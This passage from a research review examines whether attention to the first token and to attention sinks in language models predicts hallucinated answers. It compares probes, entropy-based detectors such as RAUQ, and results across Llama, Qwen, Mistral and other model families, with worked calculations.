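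They trained probes to predict this risk from the prompt's internal vectors in five models with up to 9 billion parameters. On SQuAD, the best probe's AUROC was 0.005 to 0.108 lower than that of the best detector that could use the answer, depending on the model. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the gap reached 0.139. Their "attention probe" learns its own weights for the positions in the prompt and does not use the model's attention weights.

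A probe on the prompt may also learn to recognize hard questions without learning anything about the model. For example, a question that mentions a recent year is probably about something too new for the training data. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested for this by comparing probes on the last prompt position with classifiers given only the question's text and category. On a new set of 784 questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B was at most about 3 percentage points more accurate at predicting correct answers than the best of these classifiers. For Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage was 21 to 25 points on two standard datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA. A claim that first-token attention in the prompt predicts errors would need the same comparison.

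One plausible source of such a signal is a group of attention heads that retrieve facts about a named person or thing. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) studied these heads in Google's Gemma 2 models. Early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads move facts about whatever it names to the end of the prompt, where the model starts its answer. When the model does not recognize the name, as with the invented basketball player Wilson Brown, the later heads attend to the name less.

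The attention that an unfamiliar name loses must go to other tokens, and the first token is an obvious candidate. Suppose the exponentials of a head's scores are 3 for the first token, 6 for a familiar name and 1 for all other tokens combined. The first token then gets 3/10 of the attention, or 0.30. If an unfamiliar name reduces the 6 to 1, the first token gets 3/5, or 0.60. Ferrando and colleagues measured attention to the name, so whether the lost attention goes to the first token remains untested.

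Prompt signals may also be weakest for the questions that models get wrong most often. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) blocked attention to the question's key words in 12 models and checked whether a probe's classification of the answer changed. It changed for some answers but not for others, and removing the whole question made little difference to the classifications in the second group. Those answers tended to be about obscure subjects and were less accurate. The probe must have relied on the answer itself, which does not exist during the prompt pass.

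### The first answer token

*The First Token Knows*, the paper by Gabriel and Wang, is about the first token of the answer, not of the input, and about output probabilities, not attention. Gabriel and Wang take the 100 most probable tokens at that step, rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, and calculate their entropy H. The confidence score is

φ = 1 − H / log 100

The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 tokens are equally likely. An even split between two tokens gives 0.85. The calculation skips punctuation and openings such as "Answer:", but it works best for short answers, because in a reply that starts with "It is", the fact comes two tokens later.

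Across three models and two datasets, φ had an average AUROC of 0.820. Sampling ten more answers and grouping them by meaning gave 0.793, and combining the two methods gave an AUROC only 0.021 higher on average than φ alone. Much of the uncertainty that sampling reveals is therefore already detectable when the answer begins. Gabriel and Wang do not expect φ to catch errors the model states with high confidence.

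Researchers could test whether first-token attention adds information beyond the output probabilities. They could measure it in the row that produces the same answer token, then compare right and wrong answers with similar values of φ. If attention still separates them, it might help detect the confident errors that φ misses.

### Attention while the model writes its answer

The most detailed comparison of attention before and during the answer comes from van Dijk. At a position that can attend to T tokens, van Dijk's measure of uneven attention is

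D = log T − H

where H is the entropy of the attention weights. D is 0 if every token gets the same weight and log T if one token gets all of it. The method averages D over the answer tokens, which leaves one number per head, and trains a logistic regression on these numbers with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero.

Three models answered questions from four datasets. TriviaQA tests general knowledge, TruthfulQA offers a choice of lettered answers, HotpotQA supplies passages to answer from, and GSM8K contains mathematics problems. The probe's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was well above chance throughout:

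| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

On TruthfulQA the model had to answer with a single letter, so the signal must be present at or very near the first answer token. But each run had only 272 questions, far fewer than on the other datasets. The TriviaQA results for Llama and Mistral are identical to three decimal places in AUROC, accuracy and calibration, including the spread of each, so they may contain a copying error.

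On TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, the AUROC was 0.77 from the prompt tokens, 0.87 from the answer tokens and 0.82 from both together, probably because the prompt mixed less informative values into each average. The answer-only AUROC was 0.835 in the main results, 0.858 in a set of ablations and 0.871 in this comparison, so differences of a few hundredths mean little, but the gap of 0.10 between prompt and answer is larger than this variation.

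The prompt result shows that some of the signal exists before the model writes anything. Van Dijk suggests that ambiguous prompts or missing context may be responsible. The signal could also reflect how hard the questions are. Length, with an AUROC of 0.44, was the only prompt feature among the controls, so Kazei's objection still applies.

The other controls were properties of the output. The presence of final punctuation had an AUROC of 0.54, and the number of digits had an AUROC of 0.48. Longer answers were more often wrong, and length alone was a modest detector, with an AUROC of 0.36, or 0.64 when reversed. The paper does not test how much the probe adds to answer length.

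Removing parts of the probe's input showed that no small group of heads is essential. The AUROC was 0.858 with all heads and 0.872 without the 50 heads with the largest coefficients. Leaving out the middle third of the layers lowered it to 0.844, the largest drop for any third. A signal shared this widely could come from attention to a common sink or from the length of the text, since both can affect many heads at once.

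### Do the extreme values fall on names?

The paper also reports that the most extreme values of D cluster on names, which would place the signal at the token that carries the fact. Names made up 73% of the words in the top 1% of values, but they also made up 67% of all words in the analysis (961 of 1,445). The top 1% is about 15 words, so the finding appears to rest on 11 names, when chance would give about ten.

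A second, more persuasive result is that names had higher average values than other content words, while punctuation and function words such as "the" had lower ones. However, this shows where attention is concentrated in general, and the signal that separates right from wrong answers could appear at other tokens.

Internal vectors provide better evidence for the fact-carrying token. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) defines "exact answer tokens" as those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct. In the example, these are the tokens of "Charleston". Probes detected errors best at these tokens, whereas earlier methods usually read the last token or averaged over the whole answer. If first-token attention behaves similarly, averaging it over a long reply would weaken the signal.

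### Why van Dijk's measure follows attention sinks

In a head with a strong sink, D depends mostly on the sink's share. If one token gets a share a and the others split the rest evenly,

D = log T + a log a + (1 − a) log[(1 − a) / (T − 1)]

Over 100 positions, D is 1.61 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms) when the sink has half the attention and the other tokens share the rest evenly, and 3.19 when the sink has 80%. How the other tokens share the remaining attention matters less. With the sink at 80%, moving all the remaining attention onto a single token would raise D by 0.92, compared with the 1.57 added by raising the sink's share from 50% to 80%.

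In Llama models, the first token is usually the strongest attention sink, so van Dijk's probe may rely heavily on first-token attention in Llama-3.2-3B. Recalculating D without the first token, and recording the first token's share separately, would show whether it does.

The role of sinks might also explain a tension in the paper. Van Dijk assumes that evenly spread attention signals doubt, yet wrong answers had more extreme concentration than right ones, and the gap widened toward the highest values. The paper attributes this to misplaced confidence. But if evenly spread attention indicates doubt and concentrated attention can indicate a confident error, either result fits the theory, and the probe has to learn from labeled answers which pattern predicts a wrong answer in each head.

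The first-token hypothesis more definitely predicts that wrong answers should have higher values of D. If heads default to the first token when they find nothing relevant, their attention becomes more concentrated as support disappears. Van Dijk observed a difference in that direction, but length could explain it more simply, because wrong answers tended to be longer and D can rise with length alone. With half the attention fixed on one token, D rises from 1.61 to 1.96 when the text grows from 100 to 200 positions.

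### Translation models concentrate from the first step

Research on machine translation has tracked attention step by step and found the same unexpected direction. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) proposed detecting hallucinated translations by their unusual attention to the source sentence. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) extended the method to every layer of a German-to-English model and compared 324 hallucinated translations with 2,882 correct ones.

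Their measure is the Wasserstein distance between the attention weights and an even spread. This is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of attention moved times the distance it travels. They introduce low values as the warning sign, but hallucinated translations had a higher average than non-hallucinated ones, 0.296 compared with 0.249. Attention also moved less between steps in the hallucinated translations, by 0.082 compared with 0.124.

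Attention moved around the source sentence during roughly the first quarter of a correct translation and then settled, but in hallucinated translations it was concentrated from the first step. The effect was clearest in translations completely detached from the source, where the same source position received the most attention at nearly every step. A score based on this consistency detected these detached translations with an AUROC of 0.957.

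Onyshchuk and colleagues describe the attention in hallucinated translations as concentrated on punctuation or the end-of-sentence token, which resembles the attention of a head that has defaulted to a sink. But the Wasserstein distance also depends on the sink's position. If positions run from 0 to 1 and one token gets all the attention, the distance is 0.5 for a token at either end of a long sentence and 0.25 for one in the middle. Some of the difference in distance between hallucinated and correct translations could therefore come from the sink's position.

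This model also has a separate attention step for the source sentence, so its sinks aren't necessarily first tokens. The method worked much less well on summaries, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries) of 57.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model can attend to the right part of a document and still misstate its content.

### After the first wrong token

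Output probabilities are much better for detecting the start of a hallucination than its continuation. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) used answers from three Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B in which annotators had marked each unsupported passage. Predictive entropy had an AUROC close to 0.8 for the first token of such a passage, but only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens.

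A likely reason is that the early tokens of an answer largely determine the rest. If a tokenizer splits "Charleston" into "Char" and "leston", the model may be uncertain about the first token, but once it has generated "Char", "leston" is almost certain to follow. Entropy then drops even if Charleston is the wrong answer.

First-token attention in copying heads might stay high for longer. If "Charleston" does not occur in the prompt, these heads have nothing to match at either part of the name, so they could attend strongly to the first token throughout. If the model repeats the name later, the heads can match the earlier mention in its own answer. First-token attention would then fall, and the repeated error would look well supported. No one appears to have tested either prediction.

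Such a test would have to compare right and wrong answers at the same step. Snel and Oh left the first generated token out of their comparison groups because its probabilities differ from those of later tokens whether or not it is hallucinated. *AggTruth* notes that a passage's share of attention falls as the answer gets longer, and adds the passage's share of the text length as an input to correct for this.

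### Errors after sink tokens in image descriptions

*SAGE* reports that 88.4% of hallucinations in image descriptions occurred within five generation steps after the model produced a sink token. The method treats a fixed list of punctuation marks and conjunctions, such as commas and "and", as sink tokens, without checking how much attention each one receives. Sinks that arise during generation are a separate phenomenon from the sink at the first token of the input, and *KVSmooth* (2026) also distinguishes the two.

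The 88.4% figure is hard to interpret without a base rate, the share of correctly named objects that also appear within five steps of a listed token. This base rate could well be high because punctuation is common. If listed tokens occurred at regular intervals averaging about 6.7 tokens, 88.4% of the other tokens would fall within five steps of one by chance. Objects are also especially likely to follow commas and "and", because descriptions often list them.

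*SAGE* makes one comparison that seems to address timing. At each listed token, the method checks the description against the image and adjusts the model's attention. In LLaVA-1.5, 21.3% of descriptions contained an invented object with this method, compared with 39.4% when the adjustment came every ten tokens. But if listed tokens occur more often than every ten tokens, the method also adjusted attention more often, which could explain part of the improvement.

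### Early steps and early layers

A detector can work before the answer is complete. *DRIFT* (2026) trained one on Qwen2.5-7B's internal vectors, using complete answers to multi-step reasoning questions. Its AUROC was only 0.049 lower on the first 5% of the answer than on the whole answer.

In Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey's *HalluZig* (2026), "early detection" means detecting hallucinations without using the model's last layers. The detector uses attention from the finished text. With only the first 70% of layers, its F1 score, which combines missed hallucinations and false alarms, was over 98% of its score with all layers. This shows how deep in the network the signal forms, but not at which generation step it appears.

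HalluZig averages attention across the heads in each layer, keeps only the strongest links, and tracks how loops of linked tokens form and disappear from one layer to the next. On a set of annotated passages, its best version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.83 in three models, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the attention score from *LLM-Check*.

A strong first-token sink could account for many of these loops. If nine tokens each link only to the first token, there are no loops. Each link added between two of the nine creates one loop, so four added links create four. Without the first token, the same four links might form no loops. Samaga and colleagues do not report a version of the analysis without the first token, and averaging the heads hides any change limited to a few of them.

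## Does the pattern hold across models?

The change in attention that accompanies hallucination differs between language models. In one comparison of four models, hallucinated answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B came with more widely spread attention, while those from Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B came with more attention from tokens to themselves. Almost every study that compares model families measured something other than first-token attention, so it is unknown whether first-token attention changes in the same direction in different models.

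### Two patterns in four models

The four-model comparison comes from *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026). The models answered questions at a low and a high sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. The questions came from TruthfulQA and NQ-Open, which don't supply a passage to copy from. GPT-4 labeled each answer as hallucinated or not. The researchers checked its labels by hand on 100 prompts and found them correct for 92% of Llama's answers, 91% of Phi-4's, 88% of Mistral's and 87% of Qwen's. They counted an answer as hallucinated if even a minor detail was made up, and GPT-4 may have been more lenient.

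Their detector is a linear probe that takes several measurements from each head. One is attention entropy, and the others describe "outgoingness". For two tokens u and v that an attention weight connects, this is

Outgoingness(u, v) = d(u) + d(v)

where d(u) is the total attention that u gives to other tokens. The probe receives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of these sums. Because a token's weights sum to 1, d(u) is 1 minus its attention to itself. A token that gives itself 0.1 has a d of 0.9, whether the 0.9 goes to the first token or to relevant text, so outgoingness does not distinguish an idle head from a busy one.

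In Llama and Mistral, hallucinated answers had higher average outgoingness and entropy. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, neither average changed much, but tokens attended more to themselves in most heads, especially in later layers. The researchers interpret both patterns as impaired context sharing, although they define high outgoingness as broad sharing. This interpretation is hard to refute because it treats opposite changes as the same failure.

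The probe worked about equally well in all four models, with these AUROCs:

| Model | TruthfulQA, low temperature | TruthfulQA, high | NQ-Open, low | NQ-Open, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.853 | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.798 | 0.773 |
| Phi-4 | 0.818 | 0.840 | 0.820 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.802 | 0.735 | 0.780 | 0.817 |

The probe beat both LapEigvals and EigenScore in 13 of the 16 tests. Phi-4 had the highest average AUROC, 0.83, even though its attention entropy hardly differed between right and wrong answers in most heads. Adding each head's average self-attention to the probe raised Phi-4's results by only about 0.01. A probe can therefore distinguish right from wrong answers even in a model where most heads' averages hardly differ between them, as version (c) of the hypothesis allows.

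### What the patterns imply for the first token

The wider spread of attention in hallucinated answers is evidence against version (a), the claim that average first-token attention rises with uncertainty. Many of Llama's heads already put more than half of their attention on the first token, so if version (a) were true and nothing else changed, attention entropy in those heads should have fallen in those answers.

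This evidence is indirect, because a head's attention to the first token and its entropy can rise together. Suppose a head gives the first token 0.60 of its attention and spreads the rest evenly over 10 tokens. Its entropy is 1.59. If the first token's share rises to 0.65 and the rest is spread evenly over 20 tokens, the entropy rises to 1.70.

Version (b), which concerns only certain heads, is easier to reconcile with the results. If first-token attention rose by 0.75 in 20 copying heads and fell by 0.03 in Llama's other 1,004 heads, the average across all heads would fall by about 0.015, despite the strong warning signal in the copying heads.

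When a token attends more to itself, as in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, less attention is left for the other tokens combined. For example, if a head gives 0.70 of its attention to the first token and 0.10 to the current one, raising the current token's share to 0.15 and shrinking the others proportionally lowers the first token's share to 0.66. That drop would also count against version (a). But the extra self-attention could come entirely from ordinary words, leaving the first token's share unchanged. Jalilifard and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cannot separate impaired context sharing from normal attention sinks such as initial tokens.

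In all four models, though, hallucinated answers had lower Forman–Ricci curvature in most heads of the last layer. This measure from graph theory is low where information has to pass through a few links. Uneven attention lowers it, so a stronger first-token sink could produce this result, but so could more self-attention. A longer answer could too, because the formula subtracts a penalty for every neighboring link.

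Length might also explain the wider spread in Llama and Mistral. If half of a head's attention stays on one token and the rest spreads evenly, its entropy rises from 2.99 to 3.34 as the text grows from 100 to 200 tokens. The researchers did not compare answers of equal length. Van Dijk found more concentrated attention in wrong answers, which looks like the opposite result, but length could explain that too, because van Dijk's measure can also rise with length.

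### A drop in attention to the preceding token

In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues describe a more specific change. They asked Llama-3.1 8B what King Henry is holding in the *Portrait of Henry VIII*. The model's answer mentioned a falcon, but the correct answer is gloves and a dagger. In layer 29, one head attended strongly to the preceding token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where this attention dropped sharply. Most other heads gave the preceding token little attention at any point.

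Their detector, RAUQ, uses this drop without any labeled examples:

1. In each layer, choose the head that gives the preceding token the most attention, averaged over the answer.
2. Set the confidence of the first answer token, c(1), to its probability. For each later token, combine its probability p(i), the chosen head's attention to the preceding token a(i), and the previous token's confidence: c(i) = α p(i) + (1 − α) a(i) c(i − 1).
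3. Average −log c(i) over the answer to get the layer's uncertainty.
4. Take the highest uncertainty among the layers in the middle third of the model.

The second step is a recurrence, so low confidence in one token carries over to the next. Suppose α is 0.2, the previous token's confidence is 0.66, and the current token has a probability of 0.6. If the head gives the previous token 0.7 of its attention, the current token's confidence is 0.49. If it gives only 0.1, the confidence is 0.17.

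The researchers tested nine models, from SmolLM-2 with 360 million parameters to Llama-3.1 with 70 billion, on up to twelve datasets of questions, summaries and translations. They scored detectors mainly by the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality improves when a system withholds its most uncertain answers. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. With α set to 1, RAUQ reduces to perplexity, so comparing the two shows what attention and the recurrence add:

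| Model | RAUQ, all datasets | Perplexity, all datasets | RAUQ, TruthfulQA | Perplexity, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.413 | 0.370 | 0.364 | 0.377 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.422 | 0.385 | 0.257 | 0.240 |
| Falcon-3 10B | 0.351 | 0.326 | 0.110 | 0.209 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.335 | 0.331 | −0.020 | 0.156 |

RAUQ had a higher average than perplexity in all four models, but there was almost no difference in Qwen. On TruthfulQA, the dataset that includes the King Henry question, RAUQ did worse than perplexity in three of the four. RAUQ's average AUROC over these models was 0.716, compared with 0.710 for perplexity.

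### Where does the lost attention go?

When the preceding token receives less attention, other tokens must receive more, but Vazhentsev and colleagues do not identify which ones. They compared attention to each of the six preceding tokens in right and wrong answers from Llama-3.1 8B and found clear differences only for the nearest two. The remaining attention could therefore go to earlier parts of the answer, the question, the current token or the first token. The researchers suggest that a hallucinating model relies on general expectations instead of the immediate context, but they did not measure attention to the first token.

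RAUQ chooses heads that give high average attention to the preceding token, which leaves room for their first-token attention to rise. A head that gives the preceding token 0.6 of its attention on average can give the first token an average of at most 0.4. RAUQ therefore tends to choose heads with a weak sink, where an increase would be easy to see. The researchers also found that averaging over all heads in a layer largely hides the difference between right and wrong answers, so a plain average of first-token attention might hide a similar change.

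It is not entirely clear which attention weight RAUQ uses. The researchers define it as the attention from each answer token to the one before it, but they also describe AttentionScore, which uses each token's attention to itself, as a measure of attention to the previous token. Both descriptions would fit if they number each row of the attention table by the token it produces. That row belongs to the preceding position, so its attention to the preceding token is attention to itself. In that case, RAUQ's drop would match the lower self-attention in Llama and Mistral, but it would be the reverse of the pattern in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B. The published code should show which weight RAUQ uses.

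In OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, each head has a learned sink that isn't a token, so the lost attention could also go there. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested this type of sink in a different model. The learned sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. RAUQ's results for GPT-OSS provide little evidence about attention in any case. The researchers set α to 0.9 for this model and replaced token probability with predictive entropy, and RAUQ scored about the same as average entropy alone (0.406 versus 0.399 on questions, and 0.525 versus 0.532 on translations).

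### When a sink passes for grounding

Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, adapted RAUQ to detect what they call intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt or go beyond it. Extrinsic hallucinations, by contrast, lack support in the model's training data. They kept the recurrence but replaced attention to the preceding token with the average attention to the prompt's m tokens:

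a(t) = [A(t, 1) + A(t, 2) + … + A(t, m)] / m

Low attention to the prompt is supposed to mean that the model is relying on its own expectations. With Qwen-2.5-7B and passages that contradict themselves, the version of RAUQ that uses this signal had an AUROC of 0.722, compared with 0.709 for the original RAUQ, 0.504 for perplexity and 0.469 for semantic entropy. On extrinsic hallucinations, such as descriptions of things that do not exist, semantic entropy did best across the six models tested.

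As in Lookback Lens, this average includes the first token. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens. A head that gives 0.10 of its attention to the first token and 0.80 to the rest of the prompt has an average of 0.009 per token. A head that gives 0.80 to the first token and 0.10 to the rest has the same average, although it hardly attends to the passage. Excluding the first token would change the averages to 0.0081 and 0.0010.

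The formula has a second problem. With 100 prompt tokens, the average can never exceed 0.01. If α is 0.2 and the previous confidence is 0.5, attention adds at most 0.004 to a token's confidence, while a probability of 0.6 adds 0.12. Every confidence after the first is therefore close to αp. Under RAUQ's original rule for the first token, the uncertainty of an answer with N tokens becomes approximately

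(average of −log p) + [(N − 1) / N] × log(1/α)

The second term is 0 for an answer of one token, 1.29 for five tokens and 1.53 for 20. Much of the detector's advantage over perplexity may therefore come from answer length. Extending the average to all earlier tokens made almost no difference, which Hajji and colleagues themselves attribute to the small size of these averages. They also chose α from nine values to maximize AUROC on their main benchmarks, which favors their versions over methods without such a setting.

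On all datasets combined, the original RAUQ had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80 in each of the six models. Among the new versions reported for all six, the best improved on it by about 0.01 at most. Token probabilities and answer length can produce much of the score, so this consistency does not show that attention behaves alike in the six models.

### More attention to a false claim

The most consistent result across model families concerns attention to a claim in the prompt rather than to the first token. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families with prompts such as "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where X is false. In all ten models, the share of the last prompt token's attention that went to the claim, averaged over heads, was higher before wrong answers. The difference was significant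 in nine models, and it remained significant at a fixed claim length.

These errors do not seem to come from heads that had nothing to attend to. The extra attention to the claim must come from other tokens, and if some of it comes from the first token, first-token attention falls before a wrong answer. The study did not measure attention to the first token, so this is a conjecture, but it suggests that the direction of any signal could depend on the type of error as well as the model.

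*A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) found no stable attention signal. The researchers had Gemma-2-9B read texts written by other models and estimated how much each attention head contributed to signs of hallucination. The contributions fluctuated around zero, and the top heads did not overlap between datasets. However, a model may behave differently when reading a finished text than when writing one, and a head's contribution is not the same as its attention to the first token.

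### Models without a BOS marker

Mistral's sinks depend on the BOS marker much more than Llama's do. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, removed the marker and measured the share of heads with a sink on whatever token came first. The share fell from 87% to 2% in Mistral-7B-v0.3, but only from 94% to 89% in Llama-3.1-8B, where almost all of the change was in the first two layers.

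Peng and colleagues attribute this to training with a sliding window, which hides the marker from later tokens. Barbero and colleagues provide evidence for another explanation. When their small models were trained on texts that always started with the marker, removing it also removed the sink. Models trained without a marker still formed a sink on the first token, but it was slightly weaker.

This difference may help explain why TOHA's AUROC on CoQA fell further in Mistral-7B than in Llama-2-7B when Bazarova and colleagues removed the marker. If removing the marker destroyed Mistral's sink, the attention of many heads must have shifted to other tokens, and scores from heads chosen with the marker present would no longer measure the same thing.

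*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved the marker to the 16th position and found a sink there as well as at the first position. A program that looks for the marker and one that reads position 1 could therefore measure different sinks.

Most of the evidence on hallucination in models without a BOS marker comes from Qwen models, and it is mixed. RAUQ barely improved on perplexity in Qwen-2.5, and Qwen3-32B had the fewest heads with significant changes in attention entropy or outgoingness. Besides lacking the marker, Qwen models have secondary sinks, which Wong and colleagues looked for in 11 model families and found only in Qwen models, not in Llama 3.1 or Phi-4. In a Qwen model, attention that leaves the first token may go to one of these sinks. But secondary sinks cannot explain the self-attention pattern that Qwen3-32B shares with Phi-4, since Phi-4 does not have them.

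### Larger models and reasoning models

RAUQ's signal persisted in Llama-3.1 70B. It scored 0.360 on questions, compared with 0.323 for perplexity, and 0.457 on translations, compared with 0.335. But eight other methods did better on questions, including the plain probability of the whole answer, which scored 0.364.

More and Pawar report that attention features became more useful in a larger model. On competition mathematics, the features' advantage over output probabilities grew from 0.049 in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 0.076 in the 3B model. But the AUROC of the attention features themselves fell from 0.675 to 0.658. Their advantage grew because the AUROC of the output probabilities fell more.

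Output probabilities may become less useful for detecting errors as models grow. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined cases where a model gave the right answer substantial probability but began writing a wrong one. In Qwen models trained to follow instructions, the average probability of the wrong first token rose from 0.31 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.57 at 72 billion. In the Llama models, it rose from 0.33 to 0.49. An attention signal that detected these more confident errors would be valuable, but results from small models do not show that one exists.

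Jalilifard and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-32B's written reasoning made their measurements less informative. However, the average AUROC for Qwen3-32B was 0.784, almost the same as Mistral's 0.788, and Qwen3-32B also differs from the other models in size and design. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) found that including the reasoning sometimes made probes on internal vectors worse at detecting wrong answers. Long reasoning also gives copying heads more text to match, so a name the model invented while reasoning could look well supported in the answer.

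*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) comes close to a direct test. It measured how the final answers of distilled DeepSeek R1 models (smaller models trained on a reasoning model's output) attend to six parts of the text, including the BOS marker. But it examined a wrong answer only as a case study. A direct test would label the answers as right or wrong and compare the marker's share of attention between the two groups.

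### Can a detector move from one model to another?

A detector trained on one model probably needs retraining for another. None of the head positions that van Dijk's probe selected recurred in all three models. The models could still work the same way, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, and head 5 in one model needn't correspond to head 5 in another. A better comparison would match heads by what they do, such as copying.

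*CHORD* (2026) directly tested whether three detectors that use internal vectors transfer between Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-8B. Each worked well on the model it was trained on but fell close to chance on the others. Detectors built on attention might transfer better, though probably not if they depend on particular heads.

A rule for choosing heads can transfer better than a fixed list of heads. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) compared attention-based detectors on six question-answering sources, using Qwen3-8B. RAUQ, which chooses its heads anew for each answer, still worked on sources it was not tuned on, while detectors that selected heads or a layer on one source did not. These included TOHA, even though its heads had transferred well between datasets in Mistral-7B. The test covered only one model, but choosing heads by a rule, such as their copying score, would also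 let researchers compare first-token attention across models.

### The findings by model

| Models | Study | Finding for wrong or hallucinated answers | First token measured separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | Jalilifard and colleagues | Wider spread of attention | No |
| Phi-4, Qwen3-32B | Jalilifard and colleagues | More self-attention, little change in spread | No |
| Nine models, 360 million to 70 billion parameters | Vazhentsev and colleagues | Less attention to the preceding token in certain heads | No |
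| Six models, 7 to 12 billion | Hajji and colleagues | Average attention to the prompt helps with intrinsic hallucinations | No, included in the average |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B | van Dijk | Concentration of attention predicts errors, through different heads in each model | No |
| Four models, 3 to 12 billion | Binkowski and colleagues | Sink scores predict errors, with no fixed direction | No, combined with other sinks |
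| Ten Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 models | *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* | More attention to a false claim | No |
| Gemma-2-9B as a reader | *A Single Direction of Truth* | No consistent attention signal | No |
| Mistral and Llama models | Bazarova and colleagues | Often strong attention to the BOS marker in selected heads | Yes, but without group averages |
| Three models that describe images | Hoang-Xuan and colleagues | Less attention to the BOS marker | Yes |

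## Does this attention reflect uncertainty or merely accompany errors?

The published evidence does not settle this, because researchers usually labeled answers as right or wrong without recording how sure the model was. Models tend to be less sure when they are wrong, so a measurement that rises with uncertainty will also predict errors, even if it contains no other information about them.

### Four kinds of answer

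Suppose a model gives these answers when asked for capitals:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | "Paris" for France, with a probability of 0.98 | "Dammam" for Saudi Arabia, with 0.97 |
| Unsure | "Columbia" for South Carolina, with 0.45 | "Charleston" for South Carolina, with 0.45 |

A measure of uncertainty should be high for the hesitant answers in the bottom row, and a measure of error should be high for the wrong answers in the right-hand column. Both should be low for Paris and high for Charleston, so we can tell them apart only by looking at Dammam, the confident error, and Columbia, the hesitant correct answer.

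An AUROC based on right and wrong labels can hide whether first-token attention reflects uncertainty or merely accompanies errors. Suppose this attention is 0.7 whenever a model is unsure and 0.5 whenever it is sure, and that 100 answers divide into 40 sure and right, 10 sure and wrong, 10 unsure and right, and 40 unsure and wrong. Counting ties as half, the AUROC for detecting errors is 0.80, which is comparable to many published detectors, but among the 50 sure answers it is 0.5. In this case, first-token attention would add no information to the output probabilities and would miss every confident error.

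### Attention entropy and predictive entropy

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, from May 2026, shows that an attention measurement can be only weakly related to uncertainty. The researchers compared attention entropy with predictive entropy for 97,995 tokens that a Qwen3 model wrote while reasoning. They averaged the attention weights over all heads in one middle layer, and divided the attention entropy by its maximum so that it would not rise just because the text got longer. The correlation was −0.19, so a linear relationship explains less than 4% of the variation.

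They also split the tokens at the median of each measure and found different kinds of words in each group:

| | Concentrated attention | Spread-out attention |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable token | "number", "because" | "divide", "minus" |
| Unpredictable token | "Maybe", "Wait" | "sqrt", "theta" |

A token like "Wait" can be hard to predict just because several continuations would be equally good. In one response the researchers examined closely, a mistaken "e" in "x-2=e" had high predictive entropy, but peaks in predictive entropy generally did not coincide with peaks in attention entropy.

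Less predictable tokens had slightly lower attention entropy. This weak correlation is in the direction the first-token hypothesis predicts, because more first-token attention usually lowers entropy in heads with a strong sink. But entropy can also be low because a head attends mostly to a few relevant words, which is how the researchers interpret the result. They did not measure first-token attention separately or compare right answers with wrong ones.

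### Where stated confidence comes from

Users can also ask a model how sure it is. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how a model produces its reply. In March 2026, they reported that the information is already present at the newline just after the answer, before the model reaches the request for a rating. They gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own earlier answers, asked it to rate its confidence, and changed its internal vectors:

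- Adding a "high confidence" direction to the newline's vector raised the rating, and adding a "low confidence" direction lowered it. The same change one token later had no effect.
- Replacing the newline's vector with one from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, although the question and answer stayed the same.
- With a short prompt, preventing the last position from attending to the newline changed up to about 21% of ratings. Blocking its attention to the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than a control.

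The model's stated confidence reflected more than its output probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the newline's vector explained 38%. But stated confidence was no better at predicting correctness, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. An answer could therefore count as sure by one measure and unsure by the other, so a study of first-token attention would need to report both.

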